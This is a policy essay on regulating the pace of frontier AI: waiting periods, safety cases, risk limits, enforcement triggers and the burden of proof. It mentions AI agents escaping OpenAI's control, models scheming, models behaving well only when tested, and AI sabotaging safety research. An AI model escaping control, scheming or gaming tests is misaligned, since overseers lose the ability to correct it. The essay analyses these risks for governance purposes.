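Under the last principle, the government could act before a model posed an imminent danger. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that Amodei prefers this kind of blocking to a cap on compute. Risk assessments and evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, though they may give an agency the evidence to intervene. The newsletter thezvi supports both but doubts that they would constrain companies effectively, since a company that wanted to mislead the government could probably write a risk report that met the legal requirements.

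The waiting period is the most unusual of the five. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and would let an agency lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement. The wait would give human researchers time to study each new model before it helps build another, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

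Anthropic has begun a trial with a shorter period, alongside a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security researchers may use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer.

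Suppose, for illustration, that a company normally produces a new frontier model every 120 days. If work on the next model could not proceed without the new one's help, a 14-day wait would add about 12 percent to the cycle and a 90-day wait would add 75 percent. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

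*W* × (1 − 1/*k*)

days. The table gives the delay, and the increase in the 120-day cycle, for three values of *k*.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days (2%) | 10 days (8%) | 15 days (13%) |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days (8%) | 40 days (33%) | 60 days (50%) |
| No progress without it | 14 days (12%) | 60 days (50%) | 90 days (75%) |

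A waiting period works well in a conditional rule because it slows research more as AI becomes better at research. As long as new models help only a little with research, companies lose very little time. The government also doesn't have to define misalignment or estimate how much of the research AI is doing.

The rule has to define when a model is "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so frequent releases are already normal. A drafter could reduce the problem by requiring each model to be compared with the best one that had completed its waiting period, instead of with the one just before it.

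### Objections to the plan

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards the 14-day trial as hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days give humanity 84 more days, and only if all progress stops during each wait. The formula above would give 56 days if new models made research three times as fast, and 14 days if they made it 1.2 times as fast. Häggström acknowledges that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, but objects that Anthropic will not adopt one alone. He thinks the company should stop building such systems.

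Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even the waits of 60 to 90 days "too fast", according to Common Dreams. He argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically beyond its current pace. This seems right if each model speeds up research by more than the wait slows it down. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. As he describes it, the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That is a far narrower power than Amodei's fifth principle would grant.

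Blocking models one at a time may also slow progress too late. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company can also do harm without deploying anything dangerous, for instance if a foreign government steals its methods. Rivals find a promise to stop later hard to believe, but a company can prove it is serious by slowing down now.

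As a stopgap, Westover suggests barring the use of models less than six months old in AI research, or limiting research compute to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026, or even to zero. With a cycle of 120 days, the six-month rule would keep every model from helping with its immediate successor. If ε is one half, the 10 percent limit would cut the pace of research to about a third.

Critics on the other side, such as Hot Air, object that the plan would slow American developers while Chinese ones continue at full speed. Amodei himself says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait lengthened a 120-day cycle to 210 days, an American company would need a year to make the progress it now makes in about seven months. Chinese companies that kept up their present pace would gain about five months on it every year and close a six-month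 lead in about 14 months.

That is close to the worst case. If new models made research three times as fast, the same lead would last 18 months. Westover also argues that much Chinese progress draws on American advances, so Chinese companies would slow down somewhat too. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports alongside the law. The objection is stronger against a halt, or a wait that an agency keeps extending, than against the initial wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

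Others worry about the power the plan would give regulators. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules for everyone else. Months before the plan appeared, the former White House adviser Dean Ball made a related argument against licensing AI in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball doubted that one body could understand all the risks of such a general technology or withstand pressure from the industry and its opponents.

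This objection applies mainly to the power to block particular models, because an official must judge each one. A fixed waiting period leaves less room for favouritism, since every company must wait the same number of days, but much of the problem would return if officials could extend the wait for one company and not another.

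## Deciding what counts as sufficient protection

A waiting period ends on a date known in advance, but most other restrictions end only when somebody has shown that lifting them is safe enough. That condition is harder to write than the one that triggers the restriction.

Testers can establish that a model is dangerous with a single demonstration, such as getting it to guide an amateur through making a weapon. But to get a restriction lifted, a company has to show that the model will hardly ever do such things, whoever uses it and however hard they try. Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts to extract weapons advice and every one fails. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* independent attempts without a success, one can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.1 percent, which would still allow 1,000 successes in a million attempts.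 Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million failed attempts. The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use, but an attacker will look for methods the red team missed, and a misaligned model may behave well only when it detects a test.

Even if the rate could be measured perfectly, a drafter would still have to decide how low it must be. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check developers' decisions about which risks to accept before release. A drafter could set a numerical limit, list the safeguards a company must have, require an approved safety case, wait for a research result, or wait until experts and the public agree.

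### A numerical limit

Nuclear regulators use numerical limits. In the United States, they aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 for each year of operation. Engineers estimate this chance with an event tree, which starts from a mishap and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. In a simplified example with invented figures, a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 50 attempts, and the staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of 10. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is

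1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000

Every figure in such a calculation can come from records. Grid operators log power cuts, and plants test their generators regularly, so engineers have thousands of starts to count. They also know which dangers to look for. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear risk assessments cover a limited set, those that could damage the core and release radioactivity.

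The numbers can still be wrong. The calculation above assumes that the generators fail independently, but in 2011 one tsunami disabled almost all of Fukushima's generators. Five reactor cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American target, though only one of the five reactors was American. Engineers could find and correct their mistakes because hundreds of reactors had been running for decades.

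AI companies have no comparable records, and according to Bengio and colleagues, their safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested keeping the total existential risk from a company over its lifetime below 0.25 percent. Greenblatt chose the figure partly by comparing it with ordinary death rates (about 0.2 percent a year for people under 50 in rich countries), and was also sympathetic to 1 percent. Ideally, the whole industry would share one such limit, since ten companies at 0.25 percent each could together create a risk of nearly 2.5 percent.

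For biological weapons, a regulator could at least ask specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that strong AI with good precautions adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large epidemic, bringing it to 0.4 percent. A limit of 0.5 percent on the total risk would allow such AI, but a limit of 0.35 percent would not. The regulator could also limit only the added risk. These estimates are opinions, but the specialists can revise them as test results come in.

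The available figures for misalignment mostly measure how often models behave badly in tests, not the probability of a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a measure of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The probability of a catastrophe could be far lower than the measured rate if most such behaviour does little damage, or higher if the model hides other bad behaviour. Greenblatt thought that even if all the evidence about a very capable system were favourable, the chance of scheming would fall only to about 3 percent. The company would then need a further argument to lower the estimated risk by a factor of 13.

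Political scientists have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful, which provides some statistics on concentration of power. But those plotters needed soldiers who would obey them, so the record is a poor guide to what a ruler could do with machines that always obey. Gradual disempowerment has no such record, and anyone drafting a limit on it would first have to decide what event to count. A drafter might choose the point at which voters can no longer replace their government, but people could lose much of their influence while elections carried on as usual.

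### A list of required safeguards

A list is much easier to apply, because an inspector can check whether each item is there. For weapons, the list might require filters on users' questions and the model's answers, checks on customers, and protection for the model's weights. Amodei's proposed standards, which would become stricter as models pass capability thresholds, would work partly this way.

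A safeguard can be on the list without being in use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported this lapse in its August 2026 risk report. A drafter could require continuous logs of whether the filters are running, which would catch this kind of failure. It's harder to know whether the listed safeguards are enough. Companies use several layers of protection so that one catches what another misses, but two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same things.

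As models improve, drafters also run out of safeguards to specify. A table by Bengio and colleagues comparing company frameworks shows that Anthropic's 2025 policy specified safeguards for its third safety level but not for its fourth. OpenAI's framework would halt development at its "critical" level until safeguards met a critical standard, which someone would still have to define.

A list for misalignment could require monitoring of everything a model does inside the company, limits on what it can access, and regular audits. These measures would probably have made the July escape at OpenAI less likely, but nobody knows how well they would work against a system much better at hacking than the people who set them up. A list for concentration of power could require several people to approve any change to a model's training, and could give courts and opposition parties access to models as capable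 as the government's. Those precautions are sensible however likely a coup is. A list for gradual disempowerment could include Kulveit and colleagues' suggestions, such as human oversight of key decisions, but a company could satisfy every item while the economy around it needed people less and less.

### An approved safety case

With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must persuade a reviewer that it is good enough. Britain formally introduced the method in its nuclear industry in 1965. An AI developer can argue that a model cannot do the harm, that controls around the model would stop it, or that the model is aligned and would not act harmfully.

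The first two arguments can work for biological weapons. Joshua Clymer says in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* that companies could already offer high assurance against this kind of misuse. Fairly skilled contractors had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards, and the company can watch black markets for methods that get around them. If it finds few, or blocks them before anyone can make much use of them, that is good evidence that the safeguards work.

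For misalignment, Google DeepMind made one of the most explicit attempts so far when it argued in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the company, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and understand its own situation, and tests showed that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. Six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the company never defined "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

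The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though that falls below the reviewers' own threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. In both accidents one change got past ordinary checks, and a misaligned model with the same access might also need to get only one change through. The safety case for Gemini may also become outdated quickly, because it relies on the model lacking several abilities that developers are working to give their models. These objections don't show that Gemini was dangerous, and the reviewers could not establish whether Google had used the case to decide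 on the model's release. But they praised the case as unusually clear, so other companies' arguments would probably do no better under a similar review.

Few researchers think anyone can yet make a convincing safety case for the alignment of very capable systems. Greenblatt gave companies less than a 20 percent chance of making high-assurance cases if they built AI better than top human experts within four years. Such a case would also have to show that the most capable foreign governments could not steal the model, which Greenblatt thought no company was likely to achieve in that time. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, detailed what an alignment argument would look like, but did not think a strong one was possible yet. Clymer expects high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI to be at least five years away.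 *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) endorsed the cautious practice of assuming the AI is misaligned and relying on other arguments.

Clymer thinks that developers with a couple of years for careful research could become more than 90 percent confident. They would start with a system they trusted, have it help build and check a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process until they reached superintelligence. But confidence falls with each step. If each system is 99 percent likely to be right about the next, the chance that all are right after ten steps is about 90 percent (0.99 to the tenth power). The remaining 10 percent chance of being wrong about superintelligence is 40 times Greenblatt's limit.

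Companies have been describing the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had raised its estimate for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* shows that the August report splits the danger into several factors and rates most of them in similar words. A regulator cannot reliably check such ratings against a numerical limit. If "low" means anything from 1 to 10 percent, multiplying two low factors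 gives anything from 0.01 to 1 percent, which could be well within a limit of 0.25 percent or far outside it.

Safety engineers have a standard way to handle risks that nobody can eliminate. British law requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", but the company may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues think this principle could help with AI, where even a tiny chance of extinction would otherwise seem to rule out everything. But applying it still requires an estimate of the improvement. In most industries, engineers can use published standards that turn a general duty into specific requirements. Feakins and colleagues say frontier AI has no such standards yet, and that it's unclear who should decide which hazards a safety case must cover.

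A safety case covers one system in one setting, so it is poorly suited to assessing gradual disempowerment. A developer could truthfully show that its payroll software has no noticeable effect on anyone's influence over the state, and so could the makers of ten thousand other products that together replace most of the workforce. For concentration of power, the safety case would have to cover the developer's own executives, who might be planning to misuse the model. A reviewer would need to check the model for hidden loyalties independently instead of relying on evidence the company chose.

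### A research milestone

Regulators could also keep the restriction until scientists have solved a specified problem. Pachocki, for example, proposes limiting AI until developers reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring it. If the risk is misalignment, the gaps in Buhl and colleagues' sketch are good candidates for the problem to specify, because they are more precise than most descriptions of misalignment.

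The sketch relies on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, the systems should learn to be honest. Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI researcher working in a sealed data centre, which staff reset after each run of perhaps 12 hours. The developer would have to establish four things:

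- Training has brought the system close to its best possible strategy in the debate.
- A system playing that strategy is honest in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the share of errors below a limit, ε (epsilon).
- Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

If ε were 1 percent and the system answered 500 questions, about five answers would be wrong or dishonest. The argument works only if no set of five answers could do serious damage, which is why the setting is a sealed data centre rather than a power grid.

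Two of the missing pieces would make reasonable milestones. Developers need an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the system has not avoided trying certain strategies to prevent training from reinforcing them. They also need a form of debate in which a system cannot win with a false argument whose flaw would take too much computing to find. Buhl and colleagues had a new design that they believed met the second need under certain assumptions, but they did not know how to obtain robust exploration guarantees.

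Researchers can check whether a published result meets a milestone without judging any particular company. But the result shows only that a method exists, and each company would still have to apply it properly. Nobody can predict when the result will come, so the restriction might last a year or forever, and companies would push for a looser interpretation of the milestone as the delay grew more expensive. They could speed up the research by giving it to AI, but someone would then have to make sure that the AI had not sabotaged research meant to control it.

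For biological weapons, a useful milestone would be a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a thief with the weights could not restore it. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods of making models "unlearn" such knowledge can be fragile. For concentration of power, the milestone could be a reliable test for secret loyalties in models. One team might plant a loyalty in some of 20 models, and an independent team would have to classify all 20 correctly. Random guessing would succeed about once in a million tries, so a pass would be good evidence that the test works, though a real conspirator might hide a loyalty better than the first team did. For gradual disempowerment, the milestone would presumably be a convincing plan for preventing it. Such a plan would be a great advance, but it would protect nobody until governments adopted it.

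### Expert consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It proposes to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports going ahead, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates.

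Biologists once lifted a restriction in roughly this way. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The public had little part in that decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a Harvard laboratory, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents, who heard evidence for months before recommending that the work go ahead with additional safeguards. Both approvals were possible within three years because the experiments were specific and the scientists broadly agreed on what could go wrong and how to contain it.

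A similar process could work for AI and biological weapons. For misalignment, a rule would need to define "broad consensus", including who counts as a scientist and what share of them must agree. More than a third of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey saw a substantial chance of disaster, so a rule that required nine in ten to consider superintelligence safe would keep it banned for a long time. Some supporters of the Statement would consider that the right result. Critics could reply that such a rule would give a small minority a veto, and that researchers can agree and still be wrong.

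Public support is a better test for gradual disempowerment than any of the other conditions, because part of the dispute is about what kind of society people want. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) and a comment on it cite a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the Statement. In the survey, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported the current fast and largely unregulated development. However, an organisation campaigning for a ban commissioned the question, and people's answers about a hypothetical machine may change once they can use it. Another danger is that AI systems could persuade people to approve.

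Public approval of a concentration of power can mean little if the vote comes after someone has seized power. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized control of France in December 1851, arrested his opponents and held a referendum within three weeks, in which 92 percent officially voted in favour. A release condition based on public support would need a vote run by people who do not stand to gain power.

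### What the EU asks of companies

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development until rules exist, so whoever writes those rules would decide the conditions for resuming it. The EU leaves much of this decision to the companies. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risks again.

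The company writes its own test for whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why staying below a given tier keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that people may circumvent. It must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but the estimate may be a word, such as "moderate", instead of a number.

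Two companies could therefore set different limits for biological weapons risk. One might accept a model that helps a trained biologist but not a novice, while another might accept only a model that helps neither. Both could comply if they justified their choices. A company must define tiers for loss of control, which includes misalignment, but it may use another criterion for a risk that the Code does not specifically list, such as gradual disempowerment, if tiers don't suit that risk. The Code's safety chapter sets no maximum level of risk, though researchers at Georgetown University's CSET called it the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

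The flexibility is understandable, given the gaps in AI risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues describe. But Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough", and note that food and drug makers do not decide this alone for their products. They want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, with wide safety margins.

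### Three assessors and a limit of 1 percent

Suppose a regulator takes this advice and sets a limit of 1 percent on the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. It appoints three independent assessors, who study the same evidence and estimate the chance at 0.01 percent, 0.5 percent and 20 percent. These figures are invented, but estimates of AI risk often differ this much.

The regulator now has to combine them. The average is

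(0.01 + 0.5 + 20) / 3 = 6.8 percent

and the model fails. The median, which is the middle estimate, is 0.5 percent, and the model passes. Forecasters often use a third method, the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds together, take the cube root (because there are three assessors) and convert the result back. Here the odds are about 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.25, and the method also gives about 0.5 percent. So the choice of method decides whether the company can release its model, although no assessor has changed an estimate.

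The methods also respond very differently when one assessor becomes more extreme:

| Estimates | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.5%, 20% | 6.8% (fails) | 0.5% (passes) | 0.5% (passes) |
| 0.0001%, 0.5%, 20% | 6.8% (fails) | 0.5% (passes) | 0.1% (passes) |
| 0.01%, 0.5%, 90% | 30.2% (fails) | 0.5% (passes) | 1.6% (fails) |

If the regulator uses the average, a single assessor who puts the risk above 3 percent can block the model. If it uses the median, an assessor who is nearly certain of disaster has no more effect than one who puts the risk at 1 percent. The geometric mean lets a very confident optimist offset a pessimist. The choice of assessors also matters. Adding a fourth assessor who said 5 percent to the original group would raise the median to 2.75 percent, and the model would fail.

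If the three estimates come from rival theories of how AI works, and the regulator considers each theory equally likely, the average is the correct answer, because a one-third chance that the pessimist's theory is right is enough to imply a risk of nearly 7 percent. But equal weighting is a judgement, and the model would pass if the regulator gave the pessimist a weight below about 4 percent and split the rest equally between the other two. Weather forecasters can be weighted by the accuracy of their past predictions, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

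A numerical limit therefore needs a named panel and a method for combining its members' estimates, and the drafter should fix both before anyone sees the estimates. In a footnote, Greenblatt asks "according to whom" a risk is below 0.25 percent, and answers with a few respected safety researchers who would probably roughly agree with Greenblatt. A company that expected to fail under that panel would very likely propose a different one.

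### How much of the dispute a general slowdown avoids

Calero proposes a general slowdown partly to avoid this dispute, but leaves open where to set the caps and what would determine when governments lift them. The slowdown could end safely once people had prepared well enough to solve the problem, but someone would have to judge when that was, and the assessors in the example would disagree about it for the same reasons as before.

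The dispute would return even sooner under Calero's plan to raise the cap for companies with an approved safety case. If a company with an allowance of 100 units of research compute asked for 150, the choice between the average and the median would determine whether it got the extra 50. A government could avoid this by dropping that part of the plan.

The remaining rules could follow a timetable. Calero suggests that a government might plan the course of a slowdown in advance, with restrictions tightening or easing by default unless somebody overrides them. Without a cap, training runs that kept growing fivefold a year would be 625 times as large after four years. A cap that doubled each year would allow a 16-fold increase over the same period, and one that tripled would allow an 81-fold increase. People who want doubling and people who want tripling could settle on a factor of 2.5, which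 would allow about a 39-fold increase, without agreeing on which risks they fear. It's much harder to compromise over whether a particular model may be released.

With a timetable, legislators also don't have to define severe harm or sufficient protection, and nobody has to infer from a model's behaviour in tests how it will behave elsewhere. People worried about misalignment and people worried about gradual disempowerment can both use the extra years, but they still have to decide how many years of delay are justified, which depends on how large they think the danger is. The cap also keeps rising on schedule even if nobody has found an exploration guarantee or a plan for keeping people in control of their governments. Legislators could then extend the slowdown, but they would have to reopen the argument about whether the world is safe enough without it.

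## Deciding who acts, and who must prove what

Once a drafter has chosen a harm, a trigger, a consequence and a release condition, they must decide whether the rule takes effect automatically when a model crosses the threshold or an official decides whether to act. The drafter must also decide whether the government has to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer has to prove that it is safe, because whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. When experts disagree about a risk, these two choices largely determine whether the rule restrains anyone.

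### Automatic triggers and officials with discretion

The difference can be a single word in the statute. A law is automatic if the regulator "shall" suspend any model that escapes its developer's control, and discretionary if the regulator "may" suspend it.

If the automatic law had been in force when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to shut down the model as soon as investigators confirmed the escape. Under the discretionary law, an official would have had to weigh the escape against the damage to customers, investors and America's lead over China, probably while the company's executives were calling the White House. Officials in that position have good reason to wait, because suspending a safe model causes losses that everyone can see, while leaving a dangerous one running may turn out to do no harm, in which case nobody learns of the mistake.

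An automatic trigger also treats rival companies alike and lets them plan. But it responds only to what its drafter foresaw. It would halt a safe model that failed a flawed test, and miss a dangerous one that did something nobody had thought to test. Companies that know the threshold can also avoid the trigger by staying just under it.

Experts will disagree under either design, but with an automatic trigger, legislators argue about the threshold in advance, when few of them know which company will reach it first. If officials have discretion instead, they have the same argument during an emergency, when a particular company stands to lose billions. Legislators can combine the two designs by requiring officials to act when the trigger fires unless they explain in writing why something else would work better. American bank regulators have worked under a partly similar rule for more than 30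 years.

### Prompt corrective action in American banking

In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which leaves regulators less room to wait. Its trigger is a bank's capital, roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold everything and repaid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the government's insurance fund have to. These are the main thresholds:

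| Category | Capital, as a share of assets weighted by risk | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | none |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 to 10% | the bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | below 8% | the bank submits a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | below 6% | the regulator orders at least one stronger measure, such as a merger or new managers |
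| Critically undercapitalised | a narrower measure, at 2% of all assets or less | the regulator closes or takes over the bank within 90 days, unless it documents why another course is better |

The financial crisis of 2008 tested the system. In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that fell through these categories and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never triggered the rules. The triggers fired too late because bad loans and weak earnings appear before capital falls, and by the time they have used up the capital, a bank may be beyond saving. Regulators had often noticed these earlier signs and had the power to act, but did not do so consistently. The auditors recommended that regulators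 consider a trigger based on something other than capital.

An AI rule could easily repeat this pattern. A trigger tied to confirmed incidents or to a demonstrated ability to build weapons would fire late, and officials allowed to act sooner might hesitate, as bank regulators did. Companies could also influence the measurement, much as a bank can delay admitting that a loan has gone bad.

The comparison is weaker in other ways, most of which make AI the harder case. Capital itself protects against the harm, whereas a capability score is only loosely related to what a model might do. Bank regulators have seen thousands of banks fail and can adjust the thresholds afterwards. When the trigger fired late, the insurance fund paid the depositors, but no fund could make up for an epidemic. Some banks also fail too quickly for any capital ratio to give warning. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as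 well capitalised when its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. A drafter who took the bank rules as a model would probably want several early triggers with mild automatic consequences, so that it would matter less if one fired late.

### The burden of proof

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and kept asking for more. She could not have proved that the drug was dangerous, because nobody yet knew that it deformed unborn children, but American law required the company to show that the drug was safe. By the time doctors identified the danger in late 1961, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries but very few in the United States.

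The burden of proof can also fall on the government. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, after ten years of work. By 1991 hardly anyone disputed that asbestos causes cancer, but a federal court threw out most of the ban that year, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

For AI, suppose that the law sets a limit of 1 percent on the chance of catastrophe, and that competent assessors give a range of estimates for each of three models:

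| Model | Estimates of the risk | If the government must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 to 0.1% | allowed | allowed |
| B | 0.01 to 20% | allowed | stopped |
| C | 5 to 30% | stopped | stopped |

The burden of proof determines the outcome for B, but not for A or C. Weapons tests can often move a model out of B's position, because both sides can examine what it tells a novice. Arguments about misalignment usually leave a model there. Requiring a convincing safety case for alignment would in practice ban very capable systems for now, while requiring the government to prove that a system would turn against its developer would almost never stop one.

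How strong the proof must be matters too. If wrongly stopping a safe model costs *C* and wrongly allowing a dangerous one costs *H*, stopping the model is worthwhile when the probability that it is dangerous is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *C* is $2 billion and *H* is $200 billion, the threshold is about 1 percent. An ordinary civil court requires a probability above 50 percent that a claim is true. That standard makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad, but here it would allow a model with a 30 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. A drafter can ask the government to prove that a risk exists rather than that harm will follow, since a judge may be quite sure that there is a 1 percent risk. The assessors of model B would still disagree about whether it poses such a risk.

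Lawyers also separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade a judge of what it means. The distinction is useful for AI because the developer has the model, the logs and the test results. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) listed an option that would let an agency block further releases by a company that had not published the required tests, or had given an independent evaluator too little time or access. The agency would not have to prove that any model was dangerous. A company could no longer benefit from a lack of evidence that it had caused, though it and the agency might still disagree about what complete and honest evidence means.

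### The FRONTIER Act

Several bills in Congress in 2026 would let the government stop a model. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it went from a discussion draft to a bill in only seven weeks.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. If there is time, the Secretary gives the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.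 Each order must state the conditions for ending it.

The government formally has the burden of proof. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary also decides the outcome. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. A judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the judge asks whether the Secretary's reasoning was defensible, not whether it was right. A Secretary who stopped model B on the advice of its most worried assessor would probably win in court. But nobody could make the Secretary act, even though independent evaluators at the largest companies would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

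The newsletter Policy Gradients supports this arrangement, in which licensed specialists do the routine assessment and the Commerce Department intervenes only in an emergency. The specialists judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but an unfavourable report does not by itself stop the model.

A more basic gap is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If Kaplan counted operations the way the bill does, the Secretary could not suspend those models, however dangerous they were. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

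### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that other harms, such as fraud using AI, would not count.

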